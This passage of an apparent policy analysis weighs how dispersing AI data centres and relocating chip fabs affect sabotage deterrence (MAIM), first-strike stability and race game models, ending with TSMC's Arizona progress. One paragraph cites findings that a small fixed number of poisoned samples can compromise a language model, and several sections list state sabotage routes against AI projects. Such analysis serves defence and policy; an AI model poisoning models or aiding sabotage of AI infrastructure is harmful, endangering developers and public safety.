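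Spare capacity is useful only if it is located away from the sites it would replace. To replace the loss of four sites, a state with four large sites would need four more of the same size, which hold ten units of capacity in total. A state with forty small sites would need four more small ones, which hold one unit in total. Dispersal therefore reduces the spare capacity needed to a tenth.

A short reconstitution time can substitute for all of this. Suppose one site is destroyed and takes 24 months to replace. The four-site state loses ten units for 24 months, or 240 unit-months of computing, while the forty-site state loses 24 unit-months. If the four-site state could rent ten units abroad within a month, it would lose only ten unit-months, less than the forty-site state. This assumes that a foreign provider has ten units available and that its government would allow the rental during a conflict.

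This arithmetic fits fabs less well, because forty fabs that share one packaging plant count as a single site. A chipmaker also cannot rent a replacement fab within a month, so a state that wants chips soon after an attack has to build spare capacity beforehand.

### Sites that fail together

Real data centres are neither equal nor independent. If the four largest of forty sites held 1.5 units each, an attacker could destroy six of the ten units by hitting only those four. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of data centres as targets, built by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The model includes estimates for eleven leading sites in the United States and China. Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana draws about 751 megawatts and runs the equivalent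 of 471,000 high-end processors. OpenAI and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts.

In the model, a country needs accelerators, electricity, water, data sets and skilled people for AI. Two competing states each try to increase their own supply of these and reduce the other's. They can attack directly, as Iran did when it targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. They can also use cyber operations, economic coercion or propaganda that encourages local opposition to new data centres. These indirect methods leave less evidence of who was responsible, which makes retaliation harder to justify.

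Several of these methods work despite dispersal. Forty sites that depend on the same power grid, or on the same cooling-control software, could all stop together. Help Net Security also cites research on poisoned training data, which found that the number of corrupted samples needed to compromise a language model stays nearly constant regardless of the size of the training set. If a state copied a compromised model to forty sites, all of them would be compromised. The Maryland and Sandia researchers have left data poisoning and attacks on the chip supply for later work.

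Old data centres also make a poor reserve. A rack of AI accelerators uses 30 to 250 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling above 100, so a data centre designed for lower densities cannot house displaced AI servers until its owner rebuilds it. A government that counted all its data centres as spare capacity would badly overestimate how fast it could recover.

The model is qualitative, and some of its inputs are assumptions. It is useful as a list of weak points, but it does not estimate how much damage each method would do or how likely either state would be to use it.

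In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Karl Mueller of RAND explains why such a list should worry a defender. Defences that leave some weak points open may be worth little, because the attacker can choose where to strike. Most defences also require a state to spend money and give up some efficiency in advance. Lowering the chance of success deters an attacker only if the attempt has some downside. If a cyberattack has almost no downside, a government may try it even when it expects to destroy very little.

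### Hostages and weapons

Unlike a nuclear first strike, an attack on AI data centres would leave the victim's silo and submarine missiles intact, so the victim could use them to retaliate.

Suppose each state can attack the other's data centres with missiles but can't destroy the other's missiles. Each state then loses the same amount of compute whether it strikes first or second, so both ratios in Kent's index are 1, and so is the index. Since 1 is the index's maximum, dispersing data centres from four sites to forty can't improve first-strike stability in this case.

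The result changes if the data centres run the attack, for example through AI systems that carry out cyber operations. Suppose a state's ability to strike falls in proportion to the compute it loses. With four sites each, the side that goes first destroys all the other's compute and suffers no retaliation, so the index is 0. With forty sites each, the victim keeps 90% of its compute and disables 9% of the attacker's in reply. The cost of going first is 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the cost of going second is 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.373. The index is 0.93.

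| Where the compute is | Share lost in a first strike | Index if missiles do the striking | Index if the data centres do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sites each | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Eight sites each, or four hardened ones | 50% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Forty sites each | 10% | 1 | 0.93 |
| Forty on one side, four on the other | 10% or 100% | 1 | 0 |

When only one state disperses, as in the last row, the state with four sites now gains little by striking first, but the state with forty can still disarm it without losses of its own.

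Commercial data centres are probably closer to the missile case today, although armed forces are using AI more. If the armed forces came to depend on the large commercial sites, dispersing those sites would be like sending submarines to sea. They could also keep copies of their models on their own protected machines, which would make the commercial sites less important to their ability to retaliate.

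As long as states would retaliate with missiles, compute is mainly an asset they could lose rather than a means of retaliation. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, compares two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages, in which each side shows restraint because the other could destroy what it values. On this logic, a stable arrangement protects weapons and leaves the hostages exposed. Moving compute out of a rival's reach is then more like building a missile defence over a city than hiding a submarine, and it may remove one of its owner's reasons for restraint.

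The index does not capture this, because it compares striking first only with striking second, not with staying at peace. A small change to Kent's formula adds that option. A state that fears its rival's future strength regards the rival's intact compute as a cost even in peacetime, so peace also has a cost, assumed here to be 0.3. With four sites each, a strike costs the attacker 1, because the victim's missiles destroy all the attacker's compute in reply, so peace is better. If one state moves to forty sites, a strike costs that state only 0.1, which is less than the cost of peace. If both move, a strike costs 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.37, so peace is again better, but only slightly.

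This calculation covers only compute. Two nuclear powers also hold each other's cities at risk, however they arrange their data centres. Losing compute as a hostage matters most in conflicts that leaders expect to keep limited, because they discount the danger to cities but would still worry about losing a few very expensive buildings.

Compute also differs from an ordinary hostage, whom a captor holds for leverage and usually gains nothing by killing. A government that fears its rival's AI would gain a good deal by destroying the rival's data centres, whatever the rival did in return. The more the government expects from AI, the larger λ becomes, and with four sites each, a strike beats peace once λ exceeds 1. Exposed compute therefore restrains its owner but also gives a frightened rival a reason to strike, so it does the most for peace when neither side believes that AI will be decisive.

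### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

If advanced AI let one side find every enemy submarine or stop every missile, that side would not have to fear retaliation, and its people would no longer be hostages. Fearon argues in an essay in the same collection that this is very unlikely, because AI would have to enable either a first strike that disarms the victim completely or a nearly perfect defence.

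A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, so even a very capable AI system could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its plans at random. If missile submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the defender could put them in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Cyberattacks on command systems would probably do only temporary damage.

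Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder. Manoeuvring missiles and decoys would overwhelm the sensors, and a state that lost faith in its missiles could deliver bombs by other means, such as underwater drones or smuggling. Economic growth would not solve the attacker's problem either, since North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match that the stronger side could win, and conflict since then to an auction in which each side bids the risk it is willing to run.

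If he is right, a lead in compute matters less than many people fear, and there is less to gain from attacking to prevent one. In the worked example of the previous section, q would be lower and the attacker would wait. The IAPS paper *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also argues that even early superintelligence might struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

Pimpale is less sure in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. The United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of a hit. AI might make production so cheap that a superpower could afford thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in space. They would only have to stop the missiles that survived a surprise attack, and Russia and China make such an attack easier by keeping their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. Pimpale is right that this is a weakness, but a rival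 would surely notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and could move its launchers out before the system was ready. It could also attack while the defences were only partly built, which is the stage Kent found so dangerous.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a successful bid for dominance through superintelligence could get around nuclear deterrence. Fearon replies to arguments of this kind that if we assume AI can have any ability physics permits, no policy can protect against it and there is little left to discuss. His objection to the method is fair, but it doesn't establish which abilities will turn out to be possible.

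Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe him. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon thinks the danger from better first-strike weapons is much more likely to come from reciprocal fear in an intense crisis than from a planned attack out of the blue.

Fearon's argument is also weakest for Taiwan, where the fabs are, because it concerns the invasion of nuclear-armed states and Taiwan has no nuclear weapons. He accepts that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on the island. He thinks the United States could counter this by protecting its conventional missiles the way it protects its nuclear ones, if it has time.

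### Riding out the race

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for attacks rather than rely on winning the race to AGI. Inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War, it calls for the country to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy's priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or to slow it down.

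In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that treating AI as a winner-takes-all race has bad consequences of its own, and Frelinger adds that countries act unpredictably when they respond to expectations about the future. A government that believes it can survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader. In the earlier example, resilience might lower q as well as the share of compute a strike could destroy.

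The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the governing US federal memorandum does not designate data centres as critical infrastructure. As a result, no federal agency is responsible for leading the national response to an attack on them.

Like one-sided dispersal, one-sided resilience protects one country and leaves its rival exposed. China might see an American programme to harden data centres as preparation for a conflict in which only China had much to lose. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* partly addresses this concern by combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which also benefit the rival. The problem is smaller if China is protecting its own sites at a similar pace.

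Resilience also conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In this regime, which Hendrycks and colleagues advocate, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. That threat works only while data centres remain easy to damage.

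## Theory: deterrence by threatened sabotage and game models of the race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a regime of threatened sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), to develop whether or not anyone plans it. They think governments should accept it and try to make it more stable.

### The case for MAIM

The argument starts from an "intelligence recursion", meaning an intelligence explosion driven by fully autonomous AI research. A state that managed this alone might soon be far enough ahead to disarm its rivals, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals fear both outcomes and have little reason to trust promises of good behaviour, so they would rather sabotage the project than let it finish. They could do this because frontier AI needs very large data centres. The leading state expects sabotage and so holds back.

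Sabotage would escalate in steps. The attacker would first spy on its rival, then might use insiders to tamper with the rival's models or chip fabs and hackers to covertly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly disable cooling systems or power plants, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. In his IAPS paper on deterring superintelligence, Oscar Delaney adds assassinating leading researchers and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States to burn out electronics. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that conventional bombing would be necessary.

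MAIM's name recalls nuclear deterrence, but the sabotage it describes is preventive. A state attacks as soon as a rival's project looks dangerous enough, before suffering any harm. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replying to critics in AI Frontiers, point out that such a threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the threat stable by making the steps of escalation clear to one another and by building large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want inspections, so that a state does not have to guess whether a rival's project is dangerous, and they want states to avoid hardening their AI projects, much as the superpowers limited missile defences.

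Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these figures give MAIM about a 25% chance of working as described, and about a 17% chance that China makes such an attack and the United States does not back down. All three estimates are personal judgements. Fearon's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives a reason to lower the first, because China would have less to fear from American AI if it trusted its nuclear weapons.

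### Exposed data centres and protected fabs

Hendrycks and colleagues list chip fabs as possible targets of sabotage, but they also urge states to build fabs at home so that they no longer depend on Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would work partly because the chip supply chain is fragile, and powerful states could block it for months or years. Each working fab outside Taiwan makes the supply chain less fragile.

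The two aims do not flatly contradict each other, because MAIM depends mainly on data centres being vulnerable to attack. Destroying fabs would leave a project's installed chips running, so an attacker who needed to stop the project quickly would target its data centres instead. The United States could therefore move all its chip production to Arizona without changing how exposed those data centres are.

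Fabs have more effect on how long the damage lasts. Suppose sabotage destroys half of a project's chips. Replacing them might take six months if the victim's government can direct new chips to the project from domestic fabs, but three years if the victim relies entirely on Taiwan and the attacker can blockade the island (both periods are invented). Domestic fabs therefore weaken MAIM, because the threat of a six-month delay deters much less than the threat of a three-year one.

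Moving fabs to the United States also changes what an attacker would have to do. China could interrupt Taiwanese production without attacking American territory, but to stop a fab in Arizona it would have to attack the United States itself. An insider could still covertly contaminate a production line in either place, but an open attack on the Arizona fab would be much closer to war between nuclear powers. On the other hand, the United States would no longer lose most of its new chips in a war over Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about that loss, so they would presumably consider the tradeoff worthwhile.

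The trade is less attractive for Beijing because American relocation weakens China's threat against American AI but not the American threat against China's, although the regime is supposed to be mutual. Timing could ease the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to get through the years until states have a deterrence regime they can verify. China gets something in return for the leverage it loses only if inspections begin before the new fabs can supply most of America's needs.

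### Counting the targets

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the same month MAIM appeared. Michael Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The first is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

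Cyberattacks have a similar problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that favours halting the development of advanced AI, notes that organisations run different kinds of AI hardware, so one piece of malicious code is unlikely to reach all of it. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), even the successful Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Data-centre operators who noticed such an attack could turn off the power before it spread. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers could train their models across many sites or in hardened underground ones.

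Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the necessary data centres are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily. Most AI companies also have lax security. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort that developers in a race would rather spend on AI.

The two sides are partly counting different sites. A country's whole AI industry may have hundreds, but an attacker who wants to interrupt one project has to hit only the sites that project uses, perhaps a handful of campuses. That number grows if the developer can move its work elsewhere. Training a large model is hard to spread across sites because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running AI systems that are already trained to do research is easier to spread out, since each copy can run on a few machines. Recursive self-improvement needs both the training and the research, so destroying the largest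 campuses would probably slow it but might not stop it.

Capacity in other countries also makes sabotage harder. If an American developer can continue its work on servers in Japan, China has to attack Japan as well or accept that the project will go on. Servers in Japan therefore protect the developer better than the same number in Texas would, provided that the Japanese government is willing to risk an attack.

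### What would trigger an attack

AI progress has no equivalent to a missile launch, which is unmistakable and lets a government say in advance how it will respond. Wildeford and Delaney describe how a state could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none would justify an attack. MIRI adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model's abilities can improve a great deal after training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from a distance, and Mazarr writes that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

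Hendrycks and Khoja consider fully autonomous AI research a usable red line. David Abecassis, a critic they answer, thinks a recursion of AI improving AI could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could react. They say most projections allow months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

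That example is less reassuring than it looks because a blackout is easy to notice, while a rival might not notice the start of a recursion. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that the reasoning is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja offer a partial answer to this problem. They argue that if a state hardens its data centres and refuses all demands for transparency, its rivals can take that as confirmation of hostile intent. Rivals can see a bunker being built even if they don't know what a model can do. But this reasoning would make ordinary relocation risky, because if a company moved servers abroad for cheap electricity, a nervous rival might conclude that the company's government was preparing to survive sabotage. Governments could reduce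 this risk by announcing such moves beforehand and by letting others verify where the chips are, which is one of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

MIRI would place the red line much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of compute in data centres. A fab is far easier to monitor than a model's abilities. Such a regime would also serve a different purpose, preventing advanced AI from being developed at all, and would give up some of its benefits. States would then have to negotiate over relocation. An American plant built only as insurance against losing Taiwan could breach a cap on the number of fabs. Under a cap on total output, the United States could replace Taiwanese capacity without breaking the agreement, but only if the old plants cut production as the new ones started up.

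### Delay and deterrence

The location of fabs matters most to another objection to deterrence by sabotage, which is that sabotage only delays a rival. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before an attack, rebuild a damaged data centre or, as Wildeford and Delaney note, train elsewhere. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both programmes without stopping either.

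Rehman and colleagues add that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes. A short reconstitution time strengthens the case for carrying on, because even a successful attack then sets the programme back less than giving in would. To deter a determined state, a rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the programme, such as attacks on other targets. MIRI considers such deterrence by punishment much more dangerous than making the project fail.

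Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop its AI project. They argue that sabotage and the need to defend against it would slow the project, and that early, limited attacks would show how seriously the attacking state took the matter. This is reasonable, but it describes an ongoing conflict, whereas the original proposal was for a threat that states would rarely need to carry out.

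They also give a reason not to protect AI projects too well. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Moving compute out of reach of hackers and saboteurs could therefore leave a frightened government with only violent options. Whether it would use them depends on how it weighs the threat from AI against the risk of nuclear war, and most governments would probably see nuclear war as the more real danger.

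### Restraint instead of threats

Mazarr would remove the threat of sabotage altogether. Under his strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and would collect as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI. Above all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disrupt, partly by hiding and dispersing data centres. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy also relies on resilience, and Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersal too.

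Mazarr thinks MAIM's supporters misread the Cold War. He argues that first-strike stability kept the peace, whereas under MAIM both sides would always be ready to strike first. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. A system may be brilliant at mathematics long before it is much help with biology, and people would still have to test its discoveries and manufacture its inventions. He therefore expects no single moment when one country gains complete dominance and its rival becomes desperate.

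If he is wrong about that, the strategy may well fail. Mazarr accepts that leaders who came to believe in a sudden threshold might be tempted to attack, and that promises alone could not overcome the distrust between Washington and Beijing. Two parts of the plan also conflict, because each state is to learn all it can about the other's AI while at least one of them hides its own. If China loses sight of American data centres, it may be less able to attack them, but it will also find it harder to believe that nothing alarming is happening inside.

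Dispersal is desirable in Mazarr's strategy but dangerous under MAIM, and there is no obvious way to satisfy both for data centres. Mazarr's strategy includes a promise not to attack, which would matter most while dispersal was incomplete and the rival was running out of time to strike.

### A game of sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root of RAND (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other.

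Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. This is a little surprising for repeated play, since players who meet again can usually punish each other for cheating, but punishment is less useful if the cheater might win outright first. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that both countries share and that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of dangerous AI.

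The factors that Root adds do not include the location of compute or the time needed to rebuild it. A simple sabotage game with invented payoffs shows why recovery time could matter. Each country gets 10 from its AI programme if nobody interferes. Sabotage lowers the victim's payoff by 1 for each month the victim needs to recover, and raises the saboteur's by 0.5 a month. The saboteur also loses a fixed 3 because of the operation and its diplomatic consequences.

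| | Recovery takes 12 months | Recovery takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 10 each | 10 each |
| Only one sabotages | Saboteur 13, victim −2 | Saboteur 9, victim 6 |
| Both sabotage | 1 each | 5 each |

With a twelve-month recovery, each country gains 3 by sabotage, whatever the other does, and both end up with a payoff of 1. With a four-month recovery, a saboteur loses 1, so neither country sabotages the other. The threshold is six months, where the benefit of delaying the victim equals the saboteur's fixed loss. In this game, relocation that speeds up recovery can end the sabotage without any agreement.

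The result is very different if only one country relocates. If the United States can recover in four months and China still needs twelve, China has no reason to sabotage American AI, but the United States still has a reason to sabotage China's. The American payoff rises from 1 to 13, and China's falls from 1 to −2. China would therefore have good reason to interfere with the move before it was complete.

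Fear of attack can also lead to sabotage that would otherwise not be worthwhile. Suppose that whoever attacks first also disables the other's ability to attack, as might happen if the data centres themselves run the cyber operations. With a five-month recovery, attacking first is worth 9.5, peace is worth 10, and being attacked is worth 5. A country then attacks if it thinks the chance that the other is about to attack is more than 10%. With a four-month recovery the threshold rises to 25%, and with a recovery of less than two months a country does better not to attack first even if it is certain that the other will attack.

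### A game of speed

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) leaves out sabotage and models when two countries would speed up development at the expense of safety. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B, which is normally smaller. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to account for the added danger of a catastrophe.

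Two countries at the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one-half. The expected payoffs are

- (A + B)/2 for each country if both keep the baseline pace
- (1 − x)A + xB − c for a country that accelerates alone, and xA + (1 − x)B − c for the other
- (A + B)/2 − c for each if both accelerate.

Accelerating alone is therefore better than keeping to the baseline with the other country if

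(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the value of the improved chance of winning. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2 (again, invented numbers), the left side is 24.

| | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for the faster, 26 for the slower | 44 for the faster, −4 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

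When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. When c is 40, it is a coordination game. Each country holds back if it expects the other to, but accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate, because it would suffer the catastrophe even if it fell behind. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly describes the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust in which both countries would prefer to cooperate.

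Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI, and the countries then collect the ordinary returns from their AI. Let a country earn C if both keep the baseline pace, D if both accelerate and F if it accelerates alone. If each country has to choose one pace for the whole race, restraint is stable when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

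If they can react to each other, they can agree that any acceleration will lead both to accelerate for good. Restraint then holds when

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

Suppose c is still 10, and C, D and F are 5, 4 and 6. If p is 0.9, AGI is probably several rounds away. The left side is then 19 and the right side 4.2, so restraint holds. If p is 0.5, the left side is 11 and the right side 13, so restraint fails. Countries that can detect cheating may therefore cooperate while AGI seems distant and stop cooperating when it seems close.

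The model has no term for an attack, the location of compute or the time needed to rebuild it. It also assumes that both countries are alike and judge the risks the same way. Abraham and colleagues list several of these simplifications for future work.

### Adding relocation to the race

Sabotage is easy to add to the one-shot version. Suppose that if one country accelerates alone, the slower one tries to sabotage it and with probability s brings the race back to even. Accelerating is now worthwhile only if

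(1 − s)(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When c is 10, breaking an agreement to go slowly is unprofitable if s is above about 58%. This is how MAIM is meant to work, but the slower country also has to be willing to attack. When s is 60%, attacking is worth 14.4 to it, so it would attack only if it expected to lose less than that from retaliation and other consequences.

A short reconstitution time lowers s, because a project that recovers within weeks keeps most of its lead. Suppose the United States disperses its data centres and secures its own chip supply, which lowers China's chance of successful sabotage from 60% to 20%. By accelerating alone, the United States now gains 19.2 and loses 10, so it accelerates. China then accelerates too, even though its own data centres are as vulnerable as before, and each country ends up with 50 instead of 60.

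China would therefore accept a loss of up to 10 to stop the United States from dispersing, which is the closing-window problem again. But the United States also loses 10 by becoming less vulnerable, so both would gain from an agreement to stay exposed. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that states might agree to centralise their compute for this reason. Such an agreement would need inspections. The calculation also leaves out that relocation protects against losing Taiwan's fabs in a war unrelated to AI.

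Quick recovery from sabotage helps in the sabotage game, because a country that recovers quickly is hardly worth attacking, but it does harm in the race game, because it removes the fear of attack that keeps both countries from cutting corners on safety. Which game is more realistic depends on whether governments are more likely to use sabotage routinely, as MIRI saw in its exercises, or to reserve it as a punishment for an unusually dangerous project.

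Abraham and colleagues also include conflict between great powers in c, the cost of accelerating. If moving fabs out of Taiwan made a war over AI less likely, c would fall. With s at 0.6, the gain from accelerating is 9.6, so both countries would accelerate if c fell from 10 to 9. A policy that makes war less likely could therefore make the race faster and less careful.

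## How quickly chip fabrication can be rebuilt elsewhere

In the sabotage game, a country that could recover within four months was not worth attacking. A cloud customer might recover that quickly by renting replacement servers, but a chipmaker cannot. TSMC chairman C.C. Wei says a contract chipmaker needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to reach mass production (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan*, 2026). New fabs can therefore close a window of vulnerability only over several years. TSMC's Arizona project, now in its seventh year, is the best evidence of how long this takes.

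### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC has raised its pledge to Arizona four times since 2020.

| Announced | Total pledged | Planned site |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants, a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Ten fabs, two packaging plants, a research centre |

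The groundbreaking ceremony on 4 December 2026 did not add to this total, although some reports suggest that it did. Wei announced "another 100 billion" there, repeating July's announcement, and President Trump added it to the existing pledge to get $365 billion. TSMC later told AFP that the total was still $265 billion, according to The Standard's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026). Boursorama's *TSMC affirme n'avoir pas augmenté son investissement dans son usine de l'Arizona* reports that the White House still stood by the larger figure when Reuters asked about it.

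The pledge also has no deadline. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), analysts asked Wei twice when TSMC would spend the extra money, and he said it would depend on the market and customer demand. The state of the fabs is a better guide to progress, and only one of the ten is running.

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and postponed the opening because it could not find enough skilled workers. The fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip.

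TSMC announced the second fab in December 2022, expecting it to make 3-nanometre chips by 2026. The building is now complete, and high-volume production should start in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). TSMC broke ground on the third fab in April 2025. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, expects it to contribute in 2028 at the earliest, which would be ahead of the company's previous target. Herald Business' *'No scraps left for rivals'* reports that the fourth fab and the first packaging plant were still at a preliminary stage in July 2026. December's ceremony was for the fifth fab. If it takes the three to five years that Wei considers normal, it will open between late 2029 and late 2031.

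TSMC builds fabs faster in Taiwan than abroad. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (October 2026) reported that the company had decided to add another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan and expected volume production there in the first half of 2028. TSMC's third Arizona fab may open at about the same time, although the company started work on it in April 2025. The comparison is rough, since TSMC may have prepared the Tainan site before it announced the fab.

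TSMC's yield in Arizona (the share of chips on a wafer that work) is comparable to its yield in Taiwan, and the company expected Arizona's output to grow 1.8-fold in 2026, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*. But TSMC also projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year. Arizona has been growing about as fast as the AI market, so it has not been catching up. It also supplies other customers. Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, said in December that the number of Apple chips made there would pass 100 million by the end of the year, according to Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*.

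Money does not seem to be holding the project back. Construction costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, Herald Business reports, but most of the cost of a fab is equipment, which costs about the same anywhere. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. That margin was about 66% in the third quarter of 2026, so the company can easily afford the reduction. Finding staff may be harder. TSMC employs just over 3,500 people in Arizona, IBTimes UK reports, and Wei says it will need 18,000 once all the plants are open.

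### What still depends on Taiwan

TSMC plans to open an advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, according to *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026). Its Phoenix fab already makes Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors, but TSMC has no plant there that can package them. Until it does, losing access to Taiwan's plants would leave the United States with a supply of advanced processors and very little capacity to turn them into accelerators.

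Other companies could fill this gap sooner. Amkor, an American packaging company, is expanding its campus in Arizona, DIGITIMES (2026) reported in September. Customers are also interested in EMIB-T, Intel's rival to TSMC's packaging method. Wei said in July that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed the alternative. The plant that completes a supply chain outside Taiwan could therefore be Amkor's or Intel's rather than TSMC's.

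An American supply chain would still need some materials from abroad. Chinese companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, and Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, as the Stimson Center notes. According to Observer, TSMC has begun preliminary talks with equipment makers about using fewer rare-earth components in case China restricts exports.

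The newest processes also stay in Taiwan, partly because its government requires it. In late 2025 officials described an N-2 rule, under which TSMC may take abroad only processes at least two generations older than the newest one in mass production on the island. An earlier version required a gap of one generation.

TSMC has made 2-nanometre chips in volume since late 2025, so 3-nanometre is one generation behind and the 5-nanometre family, which includes Arizona's 4-nanometre process, is two behind. On a strict count, the second Arizona fab would start making 3-nanometre chips in 2027, slightly too early for the two-generation rule, because the next full generation, A14, will not enter volume production until 2028. The fab would comply if officials also counted A16 as a generation, though it is a derivative of the 2-nanometre process. A16 should be ready for production in late 2026. Taiwan's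 government has already approved 3-nanometre production in Japan, due to begin in 2028. The rule therefore leaves the government a good deal of discretion.

TSMC would probably keep a gap of this kind without being told to. Wendell Huang, its finance chief, says new processes need close cooperation between researchers and factory staff, so the company considers moving one abroad only after it is stable in Taiwan. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before it expects to make them in Arizona.

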